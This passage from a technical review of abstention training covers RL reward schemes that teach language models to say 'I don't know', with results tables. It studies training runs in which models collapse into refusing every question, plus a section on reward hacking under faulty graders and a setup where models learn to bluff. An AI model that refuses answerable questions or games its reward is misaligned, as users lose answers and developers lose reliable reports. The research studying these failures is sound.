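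Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. For Qwen, whether this holds depends on the baseline. The untrained model, given the fifth option and told to answer only if certain, got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with an abstention reward of −0.5 or −0.25 led to fewer correct answers and more errors. A reward of 0 reduced correct answers by about ten points and barely reduced errors. Errors fell much only at a reward of 0.3, where both errors and correct answers dropped by 17 points. Qwen did even worse after training on random labels. With an abstention reward of 0.1, it then got 51% right and 28% wrong, both worse than the untrained model.

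The researchers also write that R-Tuning labels did worse than random ones. On MedMCQA, this is true only if more abstention counts as better. With a reward of −0.25, Granite answered eight percentage points more of the questions correctly after R-Tuning labels than after random labels, and five points more incorrectly. After random labels, its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed between 35% and 49% however much it abstained, so it seems to have learned to abstain more often without learning when to. After R-Tuning labels, it abstained on 4% to 8% of questions at every reward tested, close to the untrained model's 6.6%. Those labels may have prevented the jump to 78%, but they removed few errors.

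### Why the supervised start did worse on mathematics

Granite almost never abstains on the MATH problem set, even when the prompt allows it, so supervised examples should help most there. The table includes an extra R-Tuning run in which the reward for abstaining was almost as low as the reward for a wrong answer. Conditional accuracy is calculated from the other columns.

| Granite on MATH | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
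|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, abstention allowed | – | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
| After random labels | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| After R-Tuning labels | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |
| After R-Tuning labels | −0.95 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning alone never taught Granite to abstain, but it raised accuracy by 20 points. Both versions that had supervised training first did abstain. Jha and colleagues count the random labels as a success because, compared with the untrained model, errors fell by half while accuracy fell by about ten points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, random labels lowered the error rate by 8 points and accuracy by 31. Randomly discarding 39% of the answers from the model trained only with reinforcement learning would have left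 about 40% correct and 21% wrong, which is better on both measures than the result with random labels.

The rewards differ between the rows, but this probably matters little for reinforcement learning alone, because that model almost never abstained and so had little to be rewarded for. Using −0.25 in both rows would have made the comparison more lopsided, because the model trained with that reward after R-Tuning labels abstained on 81% of problems and got only 8.6% right.

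Jha and colleagues blame the poor R-Tuning result on the share of abstentions in the supervised phase, which was about 60%, compared with about 30% for random labels. They think the model could not recover from this, but on MedMCQA it did, ending with few abstentions and about as many correct answers as the untrained model. On MATH (the last row of the table), Granite answered nearly everything but was right on only 27% of its answers, compared with 46% for the untrained model. This suggests that it had become worse at solving the problems rather than too quick to abstain.

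Supervised training on the answers themselves may have done some of this damage, as ordinary SFT did to Llama's school math in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Jha and colleagues didn't test a supervised phase without abstentions, so their results can't separate the effect of training on answers from the effect of training on abstentions. The random-label model kept more of its ability, so the 60% share may also have made things worse.

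The test set had only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% could be off by ten points in either direction. The untrained model's 0.03% abstention rate can't come from one pass through 100 questions, so the researchers must have tested it more extensively. Chance could explain most of the differences between the two supervised starts on MedMCQA, as well as the gap between 57% and 66% conditional accuracy on MATH. It probably doesn't explain the drop from 66% to 39% or the 31-point drop in correct answers.

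### Abstain-R1 and explaining what is missing

A supervised phase has a clearer benefit when the model must do more than say "I don't know". In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B to recognize questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and to name what is missing. One example asks for x² + y without defining y. This skill differs from recognizing gaps in the model's own knowledge.

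The supervised phase used about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, roughly half of them unanswerable. GRPO followed, mostly on mathematics, with about 30% unanswerable questions. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly named | −1 | +1 |
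| "I don't know" alone | −1 | +0.3 |

On answerable questions, this reward ranks a wrong answer above an abstention, so a model that recognizes a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer should guess. The −1 does reduce abstention on these questions. Without it, the model abstained on 36.2% of them instead of 20.4%, and its accuracy on them fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

The next table compares versions of the model on a mixed test set. The last column counts only abstentions in which the model also correctly identifies what information is missing.

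| Version | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained and explained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised phase only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, no reward for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
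| Both, full reward | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model abstained on unanswerable questions almost as often as with the full method, and it abstained less often on answerable ones. But it hardly learned to explain. Most of that skill came from the supervised phase, since the combined training reached 50.2% on explanation even without a reward for explaining.

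The scorer's strictness helps account for this. The small language model that judged explanations during training accepted 61 of a sample of 174, while OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 153. A model that rarely writes a good explanation would almost never earn the full reward, so it needs some good examples to start from.

Liang and colleagues also replaced the reinforcement learning with further SFT on DeepSeek-V3's responses to the same questions. The resulting model abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions, the most of any supervised version, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped to 47.1%, below the untrained model's.

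### How many abstentions, and what else to include

None of these experiments varies the size of the supervised phase, or its share of abstentions, while holding the later reinforcement learning fixed. The closest test varies the share of abstentions in supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. The model imitated searches written by a larger model, some of which ended in an abstention. Error rates are calculated from the published figures.

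| Share of abstentions in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 36.6% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 38.8% | 10.7% |

Using 10% abstention labels lowered the error rate by ten points and the rate of correct answers by half a point. Tripling the share to 30% didn't reduce errors further, and it lowered the rate of correct answers by two more points. Jha and colleagues suggest 20% to 30% for R-Tuning labels and 10% to 20% for random ones, but they didn't test either range.

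The answers in a supervised phase can matter as much as the abstentions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also ran GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Without a supervised phase, the model reached 49.3% accuracy when abstaining earned nothing, but an abstention reward of 0.05 made it abstain on 99.9% of questions. A model that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches abstained on only 23.9% of questions with an abstention reward of 0.2, and answered 48.8% correctly. The supervised phase helped by teaching the model to search well, which takes many steps, while abstaining takes one. A model that can't yet search well has little incentive to search.

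A supervised phase can also teach a procedure. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used 1,091 examples to train models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for acting on that judgement. A 14-billion-parameter model abstained on 88.5% of questions with missing information, compared with 52.7% after plain reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72.4% and 63.6%. Both models' accuracy on complete questions was about three percentage points lower than with plain reinforcement learning. The method also changed the reward, so the increase in abstention can't be attributed to the supervised phase alone.

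### When a prompt is enough

Prompting did as well as plain reinforcement learning in the same experiments. Gu and colleagues told the untrained models to check whether they had all the necessary information and to name anything that was missing. The 14-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7%, and the larger model's rose from 21.1% to 65.8%. Accuracy on complete questions fell by about three points for both models.

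If the prompt already produces some abstentions, reinforcement learning can usually build on them. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 6.0% of Natural Questions when prompted to do so if unsure. GRPO raised this to 53.6% without abstention labels, using rewards of +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. Errors fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%.

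Developers can also lose these early abstentions by training for accuracy first. Gao and colleagues trained a model first with an ordinary binary reward, then with one that rewarded abstention when no answer in a group was correct. The first stage eliminated abstention and the second did not restore it, so the final model abstained on 0% of questions and got 44.5% wrong. When they used the second reward on half the data in the first stage, the final model abstained on 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong.

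The prompt probably has to stay during training. *RULE* (2025) taught models to refuse questions about a chosen topic, which is a different goal from admitting ignorance. In one test, the researchers used a prompt to get the first refusals, then removed it for reinforcement learning. The resulting model refused too rarely and did worse than one that had started with supervised refusals. A developer who wants abstention without a special prompt may therefore benefit more from a supervised phase.

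The developer should first measure how often the model abstains with the prompt that training will use. If the rate is already a few percent, supervised labels probably have little to add. If it is close to zero, the limited evidence supports starting with around 10% abstentions, placed on questions the model actually gets wrong. The developer should then check conditional accuracy before starting reinforcement learning, because Granite's results on MATH show that later rewards may not repair damage from the supervised phase.

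## Why can a penalty for errors make a model refuse everything?

A model may abstain on everything because, at the chosen penalty, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering on every question. But training can also make a model stop answering questions it would gain points by answering, because penalties for wrong answers on some questions make it less likely to answer all the others. Once answers become rare, the reward and the KL penalty have almost no influence, and the model may keep abstaining for thousands of training steps. GRPO can also cause a separate problem by replacing the developer's error penalty with a penalty of 1.

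### Two kinds of blanket refusal

If a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, abstaining on every question is the best policy when the model's chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ) on each one. If its chance is above that threshold on some questions, a model that refuses everything earns less on average than it would by answering those questions, and training has failed to find the best policy.

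Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 81.8%. The model faces 20 easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and 80 hard ones, which it gets right 25% of the time. Answering an easy question earns 0.725 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.125.

| Policy | Points from easy questions | Points from hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | +14.5 | −250 | −235.5 |
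| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +14.5 | 0 | +14.5 |

Refusing every question scores 235.5 points more than answering every question and only 14.5 points less than the best policy. A training run that teaches the model to refuse every question therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement in score, even though it makes the model useless.

To find out which kind of refusal they have, developers can make the model answer the questions it declines and compare its accuracy on each one with the threshold. Average accuracy isn't enough to tell. For example, the Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained abstained on every medical question at a threshold of 65%. It had been right about half the time on average, but its accuracy on some questions may have been above 65%. The total abstention in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment was clearly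 a failure, because another model scored well above zero under the same penalty.

*Honesty Is a Race* describes a case with elements of both. At a penalty of about 9.4, Qwen2.5 1.5B needed to be 90% sure before answering a school math problem. It started at about 70% accuracy and reached 77% to 80% on the problems it still answered during training, so answering everything would have lost points. But it ended up abstaining even on the test problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, though it could probably have gained points on many of them.

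### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking usually means that a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, because the reward is an imperfect measure of their goal. Refusing every question isn't reward hacking if λ reflects the real harm of an error. If no question is worth answering, refusal is what the developers wanted, and if some are, the model earns less reward than it could by answering them.

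In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues treat reward hacking as a separate problem because they judge the finished model by the same score they train it on, which leaves no gap between the reward and the goal.

The term fits better when the reward is faulty. Wei and colleagues' model learned to abstain on nearly everything when they graded its answers with simple matching rules. If those rules rejected most correct answers, abstaining would have earned more reward than answering, even though it was not the best response to users' questions. Setting λ far above the real harm of an error would cause a similar mismatch, though most people would call that a badly chosen reward.

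### Why the reward and the KL penalty both fade

Che and colleagues explain the training failure by treating the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The model's probability of answering, σ(v), is 0.5 at v = 0 and approaches zero as v becomes more negative. Its slope, σ'(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is 0.25 at v = 0 and almost equal to σ(v) when answers are rare.

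If the model's answer is right with probability q, its average reward on the question is σ(v) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]. The KL penalty, with strength β, pulls v back towards its value before training, v₀. Together, the two push v by

σ'(v) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)].

Both forces have the factor σ'(v), so both shrink as the model stops answering. The table applies this formula to one of the easy questions above, where both forces push the model toward answering. It assumes the model answered 88% of the time before training and that β is 0.01.

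| Probability of answering | σ'(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.11 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

When a model answers only 0.01% of the time, the training signal from the reward is about 2,500 times weaker than when it answers 50% of the time, because training almost never samples a correct answer to reward.

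The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but it does little to stop the model from refusing everything. It weights each kind of response by how often the trained model now produces it, so responses that have disappeared hardly count. For a model that began by answering 88% of the time, abstaining on everything raises the KL divergence by only about 2.1. With β at 0.01, that subtracts 0.02 points per question, while answering everything in the example loses 2.36. A penalty that measured the divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, but standard training doesn't use one.

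### Why easy questions fall silent too

The formula pushes the model towards answering easy questions, so it doesn't explain by itself why the model stops answering them. If every question had its own separate v, Che and colleagues show, training would settle close to the right policy. A real model uses the same weights for every question. They represent this with a simple gate,

v = c₀ + c₁φ,

where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that differs from question to question, while c₀ and c₁ are the same for all of them. Collapse then happens in four steps:

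1. Most questions lose points when the model answers them, so training lowers c₀.
2. Lowering c₀ makes the model less likely to answer every question, including the easy ones. In the example, the easy questions push the other way, but the hard ones have about 17 times as much total weight.
3. As answers become rare, σ'(v) shrinks and both the reward and the KL penalty fade.
4. The model could recover by giving φ more weight, so that easy questions stand out again. But that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery can take extremely long.

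The theory predicts a collapse only if three conditions hold together:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
- All questions share one gate, and its confidence signal has a limited range.
- Abstaining is an action the model takes during training, so a question it declines gives no information about whether it would have been right.

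A simulation illustrates the first condition. The model had a 90% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and a 20% chance for the other half, for an average of 55%. With λ = 1, this average was above the 50% threshold, and training found the best policy. With λ = 4.5, the trained policy answered nothing, even when the confidence signal was good enough for the best policy to answer 46.9% of the questions. The researchers propose removing the third condition by having the model answer every question and give a confidence score, then applying the threshold after training.

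Average reward rises throughout the collapse. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points and an abstention scores zero, so the average rises each time an abstention replaces an error. In theory, the gap between the average and zero shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. In the 100-question example, the average would climb from −2.36 towards 0, while the best policy earns only 0.145. The run will therefore look successful to a developer who watches only the reward. Measuring coverage on questions the model is known to answer well would reveal the problem.

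### How GRPO can replace the penalty

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can hide the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues work out how this affects the answering threshold when answers are rare.

Suppose a group of eight responses has one answer and seven abstentions, and the penalty λ is 4.5. If the answer is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65. If the answer is wrong, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is about −2.65. These advantages are the same size, even though the wrong answer loses 4.5 points and the correct one earns 1. When one of G responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is.

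An answer that is right with probability q has an average advantage of 2.65 × (2q − 1). This is positive whenever q is above 50%, so the model trains as if λ were 1.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering, λ = 4.5 | What the reward favors | Average advantage of a lone answer | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.85 | Abstaining | −1.06 | Abstaining |
| 70% | −0.65 | Abstaining | +1.06 | Answering |
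| 90% | +0.45 | Answering | +2.12 | Answering |

The developer chose a threshold of 82%, but when answers are rare, training encourages the model to answer any question above 50%. This can bring back some of the errors that the penalty was meant to prevent. Below 50%, both rules still favor abstaining.

When answers are common and groups are large, most groups contain both correct and wrong answers, and the intended threshold returns. For a question the model would get right between 50% and 82% of the time, training then pushes it towards abstaining if it answers often and towards answering if it answers rarely. The two pushes balance at an answering rate that depends on the group size and can be high in small groups. For a question with q = 70% and λ = 4.5, summing over every possible group of eight gives a balance at an answering rate of about 70%, although the reward favors never answering.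 *Honesty Is a Race* includes a similar calculation for a logic task, which also predicts a lower threshold with the division, but it includes no training runs that test this prediction.

He, He and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from full training in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained Qwen3 4B to follow an answering threshold stated in the prompt. When they reproduced an earlier method that used the division, groups with all three reward values were rare, and the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. They then removed the division and adjusted the scale of the rewards during training. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the new model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its conditional accuracy rose from about 68% to 81%. The model never refused everything, but its accuracy fell short of the 90% target.

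Removing the division may not be enough to make a model follow a stated threshold. Terven et al. trained a model without it, and the model still barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. He et al. tried the same reward and found that keeping it throughout training can make it harder for a model to learn when to abstain.

The division can also distort the confidence a model states. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfident predictions to it. In *AlphaBet* (2026), it made a forecasting model's probabilities less reliable but left its accuracy about the same.

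### Collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. To meet the first condition, they made 80% of the training questions hard (15% to 35% accuracy) and 20% easy (at least 90% accuracy). The answering threshold was 81.8%. They limited the first token of each response to two choices, one that began an answer and one that ended the response as an abstention, which let them read the probability of answering directly from the model.

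They measured that probability on 500 easy questions that were not used in training. The median was 1.000 before training. In all three runs, it fell to 0.008 or less within ten training steps and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. They forced 256 answers to each question, and for at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, they could be statistically confident that the model's accuracy was still above the threshold.

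To find the cause, they repeated each run with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving the KL penalty in place. In these control runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every check. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the researchers measured the gradient, which determines how far training moves the weights. On a fixed set of questions, the reward's gradient was zero and the KL penalty's was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward's gradient was 108. These results match the theory's prediction that the two gradients shrink together. The collapse doesn't depend on GRPO's division, because these runs didn't use it.

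The researchers tested the division separately by freezing the model and training only a small gate with four parameters on top of it. Once there was fewer than about one answer per group, the push on the gate was the same at each penalty they compared, within the margin they had set. This supports the calculation but doesn't show how much the effect matters when the whole model is training.

Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model, also collapsed but eventually recovered. It was already cautious and, when offered the option to abstain, answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. In a single training run, its median probability of answering fell to near zero by step 10 and stayed around 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. The median then rose to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still declined to answer many easy questions. In the control run, it answered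 nearly all of them within ten steps.

The recovery agrees with the prediction that a model can refuse everything for a very long time, but not permanently. It would help little in practice, because many abstention experiments last only a few hundred steps. The 7B result also suggests that a model can collapse into refusing everything even if it abstains sensibly before training.

### How far the results carry over

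Che and colleagues tested one model family, made the model choose between answering and abstaining in its first token, and mixed the data to meet the conditions for collapse. Their proof covers a simplified gate, not a full language model, in which the same weights affect both the choice and the answer. The experiments show that a full model can collapse, but not how often it would with ordinary data.

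Other experiments show that a model can learn to refuse everything even without a forced first token. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems and let it reason before writing "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.4 and a wrong answer 0, so answering was worthwhile only when the model had more than a 40% chance of being right. After standard reinforcement learning, the model abstained on every training problem. Trained with a different objective, the same model solved 21% and abstained on 58%. Under the original reward, that earns 0.44 points per problem, compared with 0.40 for abstaining on everything, so the blanket refusal was a training failure, though it lost only 0.04 points per problem.

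The loss was much larger in Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Qwen3 4B received 1 point for clearing the board and 0.5 for avoiding the mines without finishing. After standard training, it always took the safe option and never cleared a board. A model trained with no reward for playing safe cleared 67.4% of boards and hit mines on 17.0%. Scored with the first model's rewards, this second model would have averaged about 0.75 points per game, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe.

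The same thing happened to a small network that had to find its way through a maze or return to a safe square. When the safe square was worth 0.3 or more, the network soon stopped trying to solve the maze. A bonus for varied behavior did not improve the results. Arora and colleagues attribute all these failures to the reward signal weakening when one outcome becomes nearly certain. Their explanation doesn't involve the KL penalty.

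Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues, however, have trained models with a ternary reward without blanket refusal. Che and colleagues point out that both used λ = 1. The intended threshold was therefore already 50%, which is where the division would otherwise have moved it. They also suggest that the training questions were easy enough, because of selection or helpful documents, that models did not lose points by answering all of them.

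The second explanation is plausible but untested. When given documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model got more CRAG questions right than wrong before training, so answering every question would have gained points overall. But the Llama model in Gao and colleagues' experiments got more of the Natural Questions wrong than right before training, and it still answered almost half of them after training with the same reward. If its training questions were similarly hard, the first condition held and the model did not collapse. The theory allows for this because collapse requires all three conditions.

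Setting λ = 1 doesn't guarantee that a model will keep answering either. AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions released in 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At its launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues argue that training the other models on such questions with λ = 1 would at first push them towards abstaining. Their argument assumes that each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, which may not be true.

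In the puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model stopped answering but started again much sooner. Answering everything would have lost points with λ = 10, yet the model went back to answering most easy puzzles within about 220 steps, not thousands. It may have recovered faster because it worked on each puzzle before deciding whether to answer, which gave it a better idea of whether it had found the solution. In the factual experiment, the model had to decide with its first token. Neither study tested this explanation by changing only when the model decided.

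## How can blanket refusal be predicted and prevented?

A model risks refusing every question when the error penalty λ is above p/(1 − p), where p is its accuracy before training. Developers can lower this risk by keeping the penalty low until the model improves, or by adjusting the reward for abstaining during training. In one experiment, even a tiny fixed reward for abstaining caused total refusal, while an adjustable reward prevented it. Models trained with adjustable rewards can also give more correct answers than models trained with the plain ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, but mainly because they answer more questions, and they usually make more errors too.

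### Predicting refusal from accuracy

Answering every question earns as much as abstaining on every question when accuracy equals the answering threshold, λ/(1 + λ). Solving for λ gives a critical penalty:

λ* = p/(1 − p)

The critical penalty is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 4 at 80% accuracy and 9 at 90%. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov tested the formula by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so its critical penalty was 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at each of four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and highest.

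| Penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Answering threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.9, even though this was above the critical value, because its accuracy on training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. It was probably getting better at the problems, not just skipping the hard ones, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in one of the runs at the lowest penalty, where it skipped almost nothing. At a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy stayed well below the 90% it needed.

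These six runs used one small model and tested no penalties between 2.9 and 9.4, so they don't locate the point where total refusal begins. A penalty below the critical value may also teach very little abstention. At a penalty of 1.9, the model abstained on 3% of problems, compared with 2% before training. At 2.9, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in five or fewer of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

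Other experiments roughly fit the formula. Jha and colleagues' Granite model answered about half of the medical questions correctly, and it abstained far more often when the threshold reached 50%. Arora and colleagues noticed that their maze network learned something useful only when the reward for retreating to the safe square was below its success rate, which is the same rule on a different scale.

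The formula is less accurate for Gao and colleagues' models. On Natural Questions, the models' initial accuracy gives a critical penalty of about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Training used λ = 1, which is above both values, but afterwards Llama still answered almost half of the questions and Qwen answered 17%. The formula uses average accuracy, but some questions are easier than average, and a model that can recognize some of them may keep answering those. A penalty above the critical value therefore makes total refusal possible but not certain.

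### The race between better answers and spreading abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov describe training just above the critical penalty as a race between rising accuracy and rising abstention. Abstaining earns more at first, so the model answers less often, but it still gets practice from the questions it does answer. If its accuracy passes the threshold while answers are still common, training starts to favor answering again. If the model stops answering first, it gets no more practice and doesn't recover.

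They studied this race on logic puzzles, where the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. The model always earned a fixed reward for claiming, without a proof, that the statement followed. When it didn't follow, this claim was a bluff. The honest response could earn more, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. The bluff has the same role as "I don't know" in abstention training, since both earn a guaranteed reward.

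In control runs, the honest response earned its reward at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both versions therefore started with the same expected reward, but only the checked version rewarded improvement. When an honest attempt was initially worth 95% as much as a bluff, the share of honest responses in all four checked runs fell to 6–48% and then recovered to 68–85%. In all four control runs, it ended at 1% or less.

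Runs recovered only near the break-even point. When an honest attempt was worth 93% as much as a bluff, one of two checked runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 80%, none did. For a model with 70.1% accuracy, ratios of 95%, 93% and 80% correspond to error penalties of about 2.8, 3.1 and 7.1. This agrees with the math results, where the model kept answering at a penalty of 2.9 and stopped at 9.4, though the two tasks may not have the same margins.

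Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a lenient reward and tightening it once the model succeeds often enough to stay above break-even. On a harder version of the puzzles, they first trained a model with no reward for bluffing, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a stricter reward, under which the original model would have been below break-even. Three runs trained this way ended with 78% to 82% honest responses, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the stricter reward from the start.

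The researchers did not test this schedule on abstention, where it would mean starting with a penalty below p/(1 − p) and raising it as accuracy improves. If accuracy on the school math problems rose from 70% to 79%, the critical penalty would rise from 2.3 to 3.8, still far below 9.4. In the puzzles, the researchers also wanted bluffs to disappear, whereas in abstention training, an early phase with a low penalty could remove the abstentions that later training is meant to reinforce.

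### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues tested a two-stage schedule on abstention as part of their method, KARL. They first examined which groups of eight responses train a model to abstain. The most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always has the higher advantage. Early training can therefore push a model to abstain before it has produced many correct answers. With the plain ternary reward and 64 questions per training step, Llama soon abstained on every question. Accuracy also dropped early with larger batches, but by less.

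KARL changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model got the question right in any of its eight attempts.

| Group of eight responses | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None correct | – | +1 | −1 |

With KARL's reward, the answering threshold depends on how often the model abstains. Summing over the possible groups, with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, gives a threshold of about 22% for a question the model almost always tries to answer. If it almost always abstains, a group rarely contains more than one answer, and the threshold is 50%, as with the plain ternary reward. KARL's reward therefore discourages guessing less at first, and more as abstention spreads.

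In the first half of training, KARL applies this reward to half of the questions and an ordinary binary reward to the other half. The binary reward encourages the model to find correct answers, while KARL's reward keeps it abstaining on some questions. In the second half of training, KARL applies its own reward to every question. The table shows the results for Llama on Natural Questions, with the truthfulness score (correct minus wrong) calculated from the published rates.

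| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Plain ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 |
| First stage throughout | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | +19.2 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26.0 |

On these questions, the new reward alone did slightly worse than the plain ternary reward. The improvement came from adding the binary reward in the first stage. Gao and colleagues did not try the same first stage with the plain ternary reward, so that simpler combination might do just as well.

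The KARL paper says the method reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy. Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers than the untrained models in four of eight combinations of model and test set, and at most 3.7 points fewer in the others. But the models could have learned to answer more questions correctly. With a purely binary reward, Llama answered 56.3% of Natural Questions correctly, 13.6 points more than with KARL.

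Compared with the plain ternary reward, KARL gave more correct answers and more errors in all eight combinations. For Llama on Natural Questions, it raised correct answers by 7.8 points and errors by 5.2 points, which is worthwhile if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. KARL had the higher truthfulness score in every combination except Qwen on Natural Questions, where it scored 2.1 against 6.8 for the ternary reward. In that case KARL is far ahead on the researchers' own reliability score, at 51.3 against 26.0, because that score heavily penalizes a model that rarely answers.

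KARL also depends on the number of attempts and the choice of training questions. A model that is right 20% of the time will fail all four attempts 41% of the time, but all eight only 17% of the time. With four attempts, KARL more often treated answerable questions as unknown, and correct answers fell to 32.2%. When Llama was trained only on questions it got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the usual mix.

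### Making the signal for abstention stronger

TIAR, from Pan and colleagues, adds w(1 − 2q) to each abstention's advantage, where q is the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct and w is a weight, normally 1. The adjustment is zero at q = 50%, so the threshold for abstaining is the same as under the plain ternary reward.

TIAR offers little protection against blanket refusal. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, it doubles the advantage of abstaining from 1 to 2, which could make abstention spread faster on a training set full of hard questions. If the whole group abstains, q is undefined and the method makes no adjustment, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

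Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on AbstentionBench, which mixes questions that a model should answer with questions on which it should abstain. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of the model's abstentions that are justified with the share of questions requiring abstention on which it abstains. The table shows results on one dataset from each of the benchmark's six categories.

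| Question type | Llama, ternary | Llama, TIAR | Qwen, ternary | Qwen, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.8 | 97.9 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 84.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Out-of-date information | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Missing context | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| False premise | 58.0 | 58.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
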